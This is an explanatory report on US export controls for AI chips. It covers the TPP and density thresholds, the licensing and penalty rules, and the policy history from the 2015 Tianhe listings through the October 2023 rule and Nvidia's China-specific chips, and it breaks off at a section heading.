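# Why the security of AI chips and their supply chain is treated as a national-security priority

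## AI chips, their supply chain and the law that governs their sale

The United States restricts foreign sales of the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and it prosecutes people who evade the restrictions. The chips are commercial goods that cloud companies, universities and banks buy, and Nvidia, an American firm, designs the best-known ones. But US law classifies them as having both civilian and military uses, so a seller may need a government licence to ship them to some countries and not others.

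The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes these export controls and decides on the licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that advanced AI models trained on the chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance tools, and that China wants such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS last changed the rules on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. That document refers to the same chips but uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", as US government documents have done since Executive Order 14434 of 2026.

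### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the arithmetic of AI models very fast. It is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that engineers first developed to draw images for video games. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and both training and running it mostly involve multiplying large grids of numbers. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and the work takes an enormous number of these steps. Most of them do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many at the same time. A chip can also work faster by using less precise numbers, completing about twice as many steps a second when it stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16.

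No single chip is fast enough to train a leading model. In January 2025 BIS issued controls, which it never enforced, on certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, does at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so one H100 would need about 3,200 years to do 10^26. Twenty-five thousand of them, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed (a realistic figure for a big cluster), would need about four months. A single chip also has too little memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each, enough to fill twenty-five chips before training starts.

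Chips working on the same model must constantly exchange intermediate results, and a slow link leaves them idle. According to Nvidia, its NVLink connection between chips moves 900 gigabytes a second on the H100, compared with 128 for the standard slot in an ordinary server. A buyer with one server can do useful research or run many finished models, but training a leading model takes racks of linked servers, a building to house them, and up to 700 watts of electricity per chip, not counting cooling.

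### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips in California but has no factories to make them. It sends the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into rectangles called dies. An H100 die has about 80 billion transistors. To supply them with data quickly enough, the chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked and wired together vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. During packaging, TSMC or a specialist assembly firm then mounts the die and the memory stacks close together on a common base.

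Server makers such as Super Micro and Dell then fit the packaged chips into servers, typically four or eight to a machine. They sell some servers directly to the companies that will run them and others through distributors. The last owner is usually a data-centre operator, who uses the machines or rents them out. Cloud customers, who may be in another country, use the chips over a network without physical access to them.

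US controls apply to components well before they are built into servers. Exporting high-bandwidth memory to China, even on its own, requires a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Cleary Gottlieb notes that, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), every stack then in production exceeded that limit. Controls also apply at the chip factory, where a designer barred by US rules might order chips through an intermediary and understate what they can do. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires a factory to presume that any processor it makes with modern transistor technology (the "16/14 nanometre" generation or later) is a controlled data-centre chip. The factory cannot rebut this presumption with the customer's own assurance. It needs either a data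 sheet from a designer whom BIS has approved or authorised, or a statement from the factory or an approved packaging firm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies have their headquarters, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

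The chip designer knows less about sales further down the supply chain. Nvidia knows how many chips it ordered from TSMC and which server makers took them. A server maker knows who placed an order and where it shipped the servers. Once a distributor is involved, most of what either company knows about the final user comes from a purchase order, a declared delivery address and a signed statement of who will use the machines and for what. The seller can then lose track of who is using the chip in two ways. The buyer can resell the server or ship it onward, which is diversion if it sends controlled goods to a user or place other than the one on the declaration or licence. An inspector could detect this by counting machines. The buyer can also keep the server at the declared address and rent it to someone who could not lawfully have bought it, which a count would not reveal.

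### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips need a licence BIS had to turn "powerful" into a number. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which it defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the greatest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform in theory. The 2 is there because manufacturers by convention count a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations. In practice, then, one takes the manufacturer's figure for trillions of operations a second and multiplies it by the number of bits. Multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from changing a chip's score merely by quoting its speed at another precision: 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. Where the results differ, the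 highest one counts.

For the server version of the H100, Nvidia (2023) lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. According to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips numbers that have been set to zero in a regular pattern. Nvidia says sparsity doubles the speed, and BIS counts only the speed without it, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The 16-bit speed, listed as 1,979 trillion with sparsity, gives the same TPP when halved and multiplied by 16. Using the listed 8-bit speed without halving it would give 31,664, twice the legal value.

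Nvidia's previous data-centre chip, the A100, does 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, or 312 trillion at 16 bits. Both figures give a TPP of 4,992. Nvidia says the H100's arithmetic units are up to six times as fast as the A100's when the H100 works in 8 bits and the A100 in 16. This fits their speeds of 1,979 trillion and 312 trillion operations a second, a ratio of 6.3.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations a second, without sparsity | TPP | Die area (mm²) | TPP per mm² |
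|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, server module | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H100, plug-in card | 1,513 | 12,104 | 814 | 14.9 |
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |

The last column shows BIS's second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor die. Under BIS's 2023 thresholds, a chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. All three chips in the table meet both tests, though the A100 does so only narrowly. A second class covers somewhat weaker or less dense chips. Gaming cards and other chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both classes if their TPP is below 4,800.

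TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. It excludes how much memory the chip has and how fast it can exchange data with neighbouring chips, although both affect how well it runs a large model. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore differ considerably in value to a buyer.

### When a sale needs a licence

An exporter begins by classifying the product. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code. The AI chips on the list come under 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090, so a chip is still controlled after it is built into a server.

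Since 19 November 2026, the most powerful chips have needed a licence to go to three groups of countries that BIS labels D:1, D:4 and D:5, with exceptions for some close partners. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China and with it Hong Kong; the rules name Macau separately. The chips also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers in these five countries are exempt if they have a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent and the exporter files reports.

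An export can need a licence because of who the buyer is, even when the destination country alone would not require one. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports BIS guidance that the requirement applies to any company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. For example, an H100 server bound for a German manufacturer in Munich ordinarily needs no licence, but one bound for a Chinese company's Munich subsidiary does. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, and it usually refuses those licences.

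Finally, the law considers the end use, meaning what the buyer will do with the chips. This part of the law used not to cover rental. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent the use of chips abroad that it could not buy. The rule of November 2026 limits such rentals by requiring a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in China.

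BIS defines a licence as authority it issues for a particular export or other regulated activity. A licence exception is a standing permission open to anyone who meets its conditions. If an export needs neither, the exporter declares this to the government by entering "NLR", for "no license required", on the customs filing. An exporter that needs a licence may not get one. In 2023 BIS presumed that it would refuse applications for China and approve most others. In January 2026 it began to consider some chips for China case by case, under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

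US export controls also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that foreign companies make with US technology or in plants that depend on US equipment. BIS has told companies to presume that any chip was made with at least one such US tool. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a Taiwanese firm sells to a buyer in Malaysia therefore comes under US law.

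### What counts as knowledge

Several of these requirements depend on what the exporter knew, and the export regulations define knowledge more broadly than everyday usage does. Under the regulations, a person knows a fact if they are certain of it or have "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS and the courts may infer that awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning more. The test, which targets wilful blindness, has been in the regulations since 1996, according to the law blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement.

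Suppose a three-month-old trading company orders a hundred eight-chip H100 servers for delivery to an office. The chips alone would draw up to 560 kilowatts, more than an ordinary office can supply. The salesman asks no questions and files the buyer's signed statement that the servers are for its own use. Nobody has told him that they will go on to China, and he may prefer not to think about it, but a court could still find that he knew. That would be much harder to find if the buyer had shown him a lease on a real data centre and a power contract, and then moved the servers a year later. A wide range of conduct falls between these two cases, and people disagree about how much checking the law should require of companies within that range.

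### Penalties and who imposes them

BIS can impose a civil penalty on a company that shipped a controlled chip to China without a licence, even if the company made an honest mistake. But a criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute that authorises the controls, requires prosecutors to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was wilful. In broad terms, this means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

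The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, as BIS sets out in *Penalties*. The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025 and still applied in December 2026. It normally rises each year with inflation, but the Office of Management and Budget canceled the 2026 increase in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* because a lapse in government funding had left it without price data for October 2025.

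For AI servers, the maximum civil penalty is usually twice the value of the sale, because that exceeds the fixed sum for any sale above about $187,000, and one server with eight H100s has typically cost more than that. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlawful exports to China, which BIS described as the statutory maximum, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). That implies sales of about $126 million. David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, nevertheless called the present maximums insufficient, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Bills before Congress could raise them, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) from the think tank CSIS.

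BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in any transaction subject to the export regulations and bars everyone else from taking part in one with it. To stop a violation that is under way or about to happen, BIS can issue a temporary order without first hearing from the company. A temporary order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. After certain criminal convictions, a denial can last ten years, which a trader in American chips may fear more than a fine.

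Several agencies administer and enforce the export controls. BIS writes the rules, grants or refuses licences, inspects buyers' premises abroad and imposes civil penalties. It has its own investigators but cannot bring criminal cases. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, an arm of the Department of Homeland Security, also investigate suspected smuggling, often jointly with BIS. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Its National Security Division (NSD), which leads on espionage and export-control cases, works with the US Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district.

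## 2015 to 2022: the case for denying advanced chips to a rival

Until 2022, Chinese companies could buy almost any American chip sold commercially. The US government required licences to export certain semiconductor technologies to China but approved most applications, according to *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It mainly refused exports to organisations that officials had linked to the Chinese military. The refusals that led to the present policy began with a case involving a supercomputer.

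### Supercomputers on the Entity List

China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built Tianhe-2, which had been the world's fastest computer since June 2013. It ran on Intel Xeon processors, with Intel Xeon Phi chips as accelerators. An older NUDT machine, Tianhe-1A, used Nvidia GPUs, according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*. The plan for 2015 was to double Tianhe-2's peak speed to 110 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second), again using Intel chips, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*.

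In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi parts for these projects, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. Intel applied and Commerce refused. An Intel spokesman said the refusal came in late autumn 2014, according to China Economic Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects*, though people usually date it to 2015, when the press learned of it.

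The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the public reason on 18 February 2015, when *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) listed NUDT, a Chinese military university, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS wrote that NUDT had built both Tianhe machines with American processors and boards, and that the machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It published no evidence for this belief. The claim covered only two computers and one kind of weapon, and BIS undertook to consider licence applications for the four bodies case by case. In the same notice, it set a stricter rule, a presumption of refusal, for seven people and businesses, including a car dealership in Peshawar, that it accused of supporting the Haqqani network, a militant group.

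*Intel Blocked From Supplying Chinese Supercomputer* (2015), an article on the trade site Electronics360, predicted that the ban would encourage Chinese processor design. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer in Wuxi with Chinese-designed processors, became the fastest in the world, which showed that China could build a leading supercomputer without Intel. Designing such a processor takes years, so work on it must have started before the ban, and the ban can't have prompted it.

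The next listings by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had broader grounds. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which with NUDT were leading China's work on exascale computers (machines that do a billion billion operations a second). Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and the Wuxi institute belonged to a research arm of the People's Liberation Army. BIS added three chip companies because of their ownership ties to Sugon. It also found that NUDT had been buying goods under another name at four addresses missing from the list, and it changed the university's licence policy to a presumption of denial.

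In April 2021 the U.S. Department of Commerce added seven more Chinese supercomputing bodies to its Entity List, including the Wuxi centre that housed TaihuLight. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, said in the department's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) that supercomputing was vital for developing "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons and national security systems". Her reason would apply to almost any big computer that the Chinese military might use, whereas in 2015 the government had objected to what two machines were doing.

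### Huawei and chips from foreign factories

An Entity List entry originally did little to restrict chips made in foreign factories. Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designed its own chips and had TSMC manufacture them in Taiwan. BIS listed Huawei and 68 affiliates in May 2019, citing a federal indictment that alleged the company had violated US law. The listing did not stop TSMC from supplying Huawei.

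BIS then turned to the American tools that TSMC uses to make chips. In May 2020 it amended the foreign direct product rule to require a US licence for chips made abroad with such tools to Huawei's designs. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* described the aim as restricting Huawei's use of American technology to make its semiconductors abroad. Huawei could still buy chips that someone else had designed. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) ended that option in August by extending the licence requirement to sales in which a listed Huawei company was the buyer, an intermediary or the final user.

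Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said in May that Huawei had responded to the 2019 listing with an "indigenization effort" that was "still dependent on U.S. technologies", according to Converge Digest. Ross meant this as a justification, but he was also conceding that the first restriction had pushed Huawei to replace American suppliers. The law firm Skadden (2020) saw a similar risk that chip factories outside the United States would speed up their search for equipment from non-American suppliers.

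### The 2021 commission and Sullivan's speech

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. The commission published its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* called AI "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology" because a machine that perceives, judges and acts faster and more accurately than a person is an advantage in any field, civilian or military.

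The commissioners doubted that controls on AI algorithms would work, since the algorithms were already widely available. They saw more promise in controlling hardware, chiefly the equipment for making chips more than the chips themselves. In *Blueprint for Action* (2021), NSCAI asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse export licenses by default for advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, in order to stay two generations ahead of China. Regulators had long aimed for that lead in practice, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, and the commission wanted to make it formal policy.

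The commission proposed much milder rules for the chips themselves. It warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" could substantially damage the American industry and make the country less competitive overall. Firms selling high-end AI chips to China would certify that the buyers would not use them for human rights abuses, and would report their sales every quarter. The commissioners admitted that such end-use rules would not stop a determined adversary. Under their plan, Nvidia could have kept selling its best chips to Chinese cloud companies.

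Eighteen months later, the Biden administration stopped treating a two-generation lead as enough. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told a technology summit on 16 September that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

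A sliding scale and a fixed limit soon have different effects. If each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last, a sliding scale set two generations behind always lets the rival buy chips a quarter as fast as the best. If the limit is instead frozen at the speed allowed today, then after three more generations the fastest chips the rival can legally buy are a thirty-second as fast as the best. The gap keeps doubling with each generation unless the rival makes better chips itself or gets them by other means.

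Sullivan also saw a second use for export controls. He said that restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and that controls could therefore impose costs on adversaries and over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities". The change had begun before he spoke, when BIS sent letters in late August to Nvidia and its competitor AMD requiring licences to sell their leading AI chips to China.

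### The argument, premise by premise

Officials never set the case out as a formal argument. Assembled from their speeches, rules and reports, it runs as follows.

1. **Computing power drives AI capability.** The commission wrote that countries with greater access to high-end chips "will have an inherent advantage" in deploying high-performing AI, a passage that Abdelhady, in *Federal AI Panel Report May Help Guide New Export Controls*, picked out for lawyers.
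2. **That capability matters for weapons design, intelligence, cyber operations and economic growth.** BIS made the claim about weapons and intelligence in its October 2022 rule. The commission warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It also tied world leadership to the most productive economy, which it expected to depend on AI, in a passage that Abdelhady quotes elsewhere.
3. **A few American and allied firms control the supply.** The commission observed that China bought 29 per cent of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment from 2014 to 2018 and had none of the largest or most sophisticated equipment makers.
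4. **The rival cannot soon replace them.** Ross said this of Huawei in 2020. The commission said it of China, on the condition that the equipment controls worked.
5. **So denial preserves a lead.** Sullivan drew this conclusion in September 2022. Thea Kendler, the BIS official who presented the new rule to exporters that October, repeated it.

The first premise is true but incomplete. AI also needs algorithms and data, which CSET groups with computing power as an "AI triad". Export controls target computing power partly because customs officers can stop a server, whereas an algorithm can be emailed across a border. If better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, the lead that denial preserves will be smaller than the difference in chips. Chan, a witness before a House committee in April 2026, agreed that export controls had left Chinese laboratories short of computing power, and said that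 the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power. People disagree about whether it does.

The fourth premise holds only for a limited time, and whether it holds depends partly on policy. A country that can buy chipmaking tools but not chips has a motive and the means to build its own factories. Denying it chips therefore makes little sense unless the tools are also hard to get, which is why the commission put tools first and BIS later controlled both. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) described computing power as the principal chokepoint in the AI race but said the advantage was "not self-executing" and would last only if American and allied policy preserved it.

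### The objections of the time

Most weapons in service run on old chips. Armed forces take years to approve a component and then keep it for decades, and a missile can steer itself with a far less powerful chip than an A100. Sullivan's Russian example supports the objection more than it supports his own argument, since equipment that can work with a dishwasher chip does not need an advanced one.

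BIS answered that advanced chips matter in the computers used to design and test weapons, process intelligence and plan operations. This is persuasive for intelligence and planning, which largely involve sorting huge quantities of data. It is less so for nuclear weapons, because the United States designed the warheads in its present stockpile on machines weaker than a modern phone. More computing power does help a country that has stopped explosive testing, as China did in 1996, because simulations can partly replace tests. But these simulations mostly need precise 64-bit arithmetic, while AI models can run on 16 bits or fewer. The nuclear argument is therefore a better reason to control supercomputers than AI chips, although Nvidia's data-centre chips can do both kinds of work.

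Critics and defenders of the controls agreed that no one could reliably separate civilian from military use, but they drew opposite conclusions. Critics argued that a control aimed at an army would also hit hospitals, universities and online shops. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* acknowledged this concern, describing a choice between under-protection, which gives competitors access to sensitive technology, and over-protection, which stifles innovation at home. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged in *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022) that the old method of restricting narrowly defined technologies was no longer valid. BIS thought the difficulty called for a wider rule. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" seeks to remove the barriers between civilian and military research, and BIS reasoned that sellers cannot apply a rule limited to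 military users if they cannot tell which customers serve the army. If that is right, some computing power will still reach the military under such a rule. This does not establish that the amount is large enough to justify refusing everyone, and BIS gave no estimate of how much computing power had reached the Chinese military through commercial buyers.

Since the Intel refusal, some had predicted that denying China chips would speed up its efforts to replace them with its own. The usual reply is that China wanted to be self-sufficient anyway, and CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* dates China's ambition to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment to long before the United States expanded its controls. The controls therefore didn't create the ambition, but they may still have helped China achieve it. A Chinese chip designer with an inferior product has trouble finding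 customers while Nvidia can sell in China. A ban gives the designer those customers, along with their money and their engineers' complaints, which help it improve the product. A later section examines the evidence on whether this gain outweighs the loss of foreign tools.

The last main objection was that chip companies fund research from sales, so a ban on sales to a large market would leave less money for the next generation of chips, on which the lead depends. The industry was also a big employer, with 250,000 well-paid American jobs and another million that depended on them, according to *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (Layton, 2020). The immediate sums were modest. When the August 2022 letter arrived, Nvidia told investors that it put about $400 million of expected sales at risk, roughly 7 per cent of its forecast revenue for the quarter. Kendler replied that BIS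 had drawn the rule narrowly to limit commercial harm, and Sullivan could point to $52 billion in public money for the industry.

A newer reply is that American buyers will take the chips that China does not. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and democratic allies. This argument works during a shortage, but it would have done little to reassure a chip company with unsold stock.

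### Two meanings of supply-chain security

Officials use "supply-chain security" for two aims. One is to keep chips and tools away from a rival. The other is to make sure the United States can get the chips it needs, whatever happens abroad.

The second aim mostly concerns Taiwan. The island, which China claims as its territory, had about 92 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips in 2019, according to an industry estimate. Work, the commission's vice chair, said in March 2021 that the United States was "110 miles away" from going from two generations ahead to maybe two behind, in remarks that the consultancy WestExec reproduced. The distance is roughly the width of the Taiwan Strait. Work was thinking of China absorbing Taiwan, but an earthquake or a blockade could also interrupt supply. Export controls would not help in any of these cases. The remedy is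 to build factories elsewhere, and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided the $52 billion that Sullivan cited for American manufacturing and research.

The aims support each other in places. Sullivan said the act barred companies that take its subsidies from investing in China in ways that undermine US national security, so the money for American supply also restrains a competitor. More factories in the United States also give Washington more direct control over who gets their output. In a report on the semiconductor industry, CNAS recommended both spreading out chip production and tightening equipment controls with allies.

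Denial and resilience also conflict. Denial works best when production is concentrated, because BIS then has only a few firms to watch, but resilience requires more factories in more places, each with its own customers and government. Denial also costs chip companies revenue that they could spend on new plants. And under the foreign direct product rule, the United States uses allied manufacturers' dependence on American tools to restrict their sales, which gives them a reason to reduce that dependence.

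If Chinese industry relies on Taiwanese chips, a war that destroyed Taiwan's factories would hurt China badly, and some people count on this to discourage an attack. Cutting China off from the best of those chips leaves it with less to lose. Restricting chipmaking tools has the opposite effect, because China must keep importing the chips it cannot make. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, asked whether the United States and its partners should restrict tools and technologies well beyond the leading edge to prolong that reliance, and acknowledged that doing so could be costly. In October 2022 the United States banned both finished chips and tools, even though the two bans have opposite effects on deterrence.

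### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the control codes 3A090 and 4A090. The rule required a licence to send AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, and the bureau would refuse applications by default. The chip controls took effect on 21 October.

A chip fell under the rule only if it passed two thresholds. The first was processing power, which the *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) gives as 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Multiplying the two numbers gives 4,800, the figure BIS still uses for total processing performance. The second was interconnect speed, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, and it was meant to single out chips that work well in large groups. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives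 this threshold as 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions and all connections but excluding traffic to the chip's working memory.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second, just above the first threshold, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS very likely had this chip in mind when it chose the numbers. But the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so a designer could avoid it by slowing the links without reducing computing speed. Nvidia soon sold China chips that BIS later described as offering "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSIS (2025) recounts.

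BIS separately required a licence for chips and other items bound for a Chinese supercomputer capable of 100 petaflops at 64 bits within a specified volume. Kendler called such machines exascale, though 100 petaflops is a tenth of an exaflop. The enlarged Tianhe-2, at 110 petaflops, would have exceeded the threshold. BIS also tightened the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the four added in 2015, the five added in 2019 and the seven added in April 2021.

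The rest of the rule dealt with manufacturing. BIS restricted the supply of American tools to Chinese factories that could make advanced memory or logic chips of the 16/14 nanometre generation or better. It also required US citizens and residents to get a licence before supporting such factories, even when they could not find out what the chips were for. Kendler defended the rule by quoting the commission on the power of AI, but the rule went well beyond the commission's 2021 advice. The commission had asked for certificates and sales reports on AI chips, whereas BIS would refuse licences by default.

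BIS justified the controls by citing Chinese military planning and logistics, autonomous weapons systems, electronic warfare, signals intelligence, calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It also cited an American intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It did not cite commercial rivalry, although Sullivan had described the same technologies three weeks earlier as sources of economic growth as well as military power. Asked how BIS defined AI, Kendler said the controls depended only on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI. A Chinese hospital therefore needed the same licence as a Chinese weapons laboratory to buy the same server, and could expect the same decision.

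The Chinese government did not accept that the purpose was military. On 8 October foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony, and said the measures would backfire. In December China opened a case at the World Trade Organization. The United States replied that the organisation was not the place to settle questions of national security.

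China took more tangible measures in 2023. In May its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, the American memory maker, citing security risks in its products. In July the commerce ministry, also citing national security, announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. Both metals are used in some semiconductors, and China is the largest producer of each. Two years earlier, Sullivan (2021) had warned in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* of competitors who dominated critical supply chains and used that dominance "coercively". China described the American chip rule in the same way.

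## 2023 and 2024: tighter thresholds and the first enforcement campaign

### The A800 and H800

By early November 2022, a month after BIS published its rule, Chinese server makers were advertising Nvidia's A800 as a replacement for the A100. According to eeNews Europe, a Chinese distributor listed its link speed as 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit (Euronews, 2022). Nvidia had to lock the speed because, as Arent Fox noted, the rule also covered any chip that a user could program to reach 600 gigabytes a second.

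In 2023 Nvidia did much the same to the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, had links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. It also lost nearly all its speed at 64 bits, the precision that nuclear simulations mostly need, but it was as fast as the H100 in the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI uses. Its TPP was therefore 15,832, more than three times the A100's. Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a licence, even though they were unlikely to get one for the slower A100.

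Reducing link speed slows training surprisingly little. Suppose a group of A100s spends 80 milliseconds of each training step calculating and 20 exchanging results. On A800s, whose links run at two-thirds of the speed, the exchange would take 30 milliseconds and the whole step would take 110 milliseconds instead of 100. A buyer could make up most of the difference by adding a tenth more chips. Engineers can reduce the delay further by having the chips send one set of results while they calculate the next. Nvidia's change also did not affect data traveling between servers, which goes over network equipment much slower than Nvidia's links.

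### The rule of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the test on 17 October 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) says that it removed "interconnect bandwidth" and added a performance density threshold to head off future workarounds. In the rule itself, BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate test, but the new thresholds do not contain it. The A800 has the same 826-square-millimetre die as the A100, so its results under the old and new rules are easy to compare.

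| Rule | Test | A800 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | At least 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and links of at least 600 gigabytes a second | 624 trillion; 400 gigabytes | Fails on links, so no licence needed |
| October 2023 | TPP of at least 4,800 | 4,992 | Licence needed |
| October 2023, alternative | TPP of at least 1,600, and density of at least 5.92 | 4,992; 6.04 | Licence needed |

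The density threshold makes it harder to avoid the licence requirement by splitting a chip into smaller ones, a workaround nobody needed while the A800 was legal. If a designer cut an H100 into four, each chip would have a TPP of 3,958, and a buyer could order four times as many. But each chip would have a quarter of the area as well as a quarter of the speed, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a licence. To get below the TPP floor of 1,600, the designer would have to cut the H100 into ten, and the buyer would have to house and connect ten times as many chips.

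BIS was more lenient with weaker chips. The second class covered data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter could notify BIS before the first shipment of these chips to China, and BIS had 25 days to allow the sale or require a licence application. The same procedure applied to gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered its RTX 4090 gaming card, along with the A800 and H800.

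A designer could still stay under the limits by building a large die that did less arithmetic. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that enabled AI, she would control it "the very next day", but BIS did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

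The 2023 rule was due to take effect on 17 November. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia was pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls on its data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more were "effective immediately" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had explained in the rule that it disliked delays because a six-month wait in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. By then, however, Chinese buyers had had almost a year to buy A800s, and BIS did not require them to return the chips.

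### Buyers with Chinese parents

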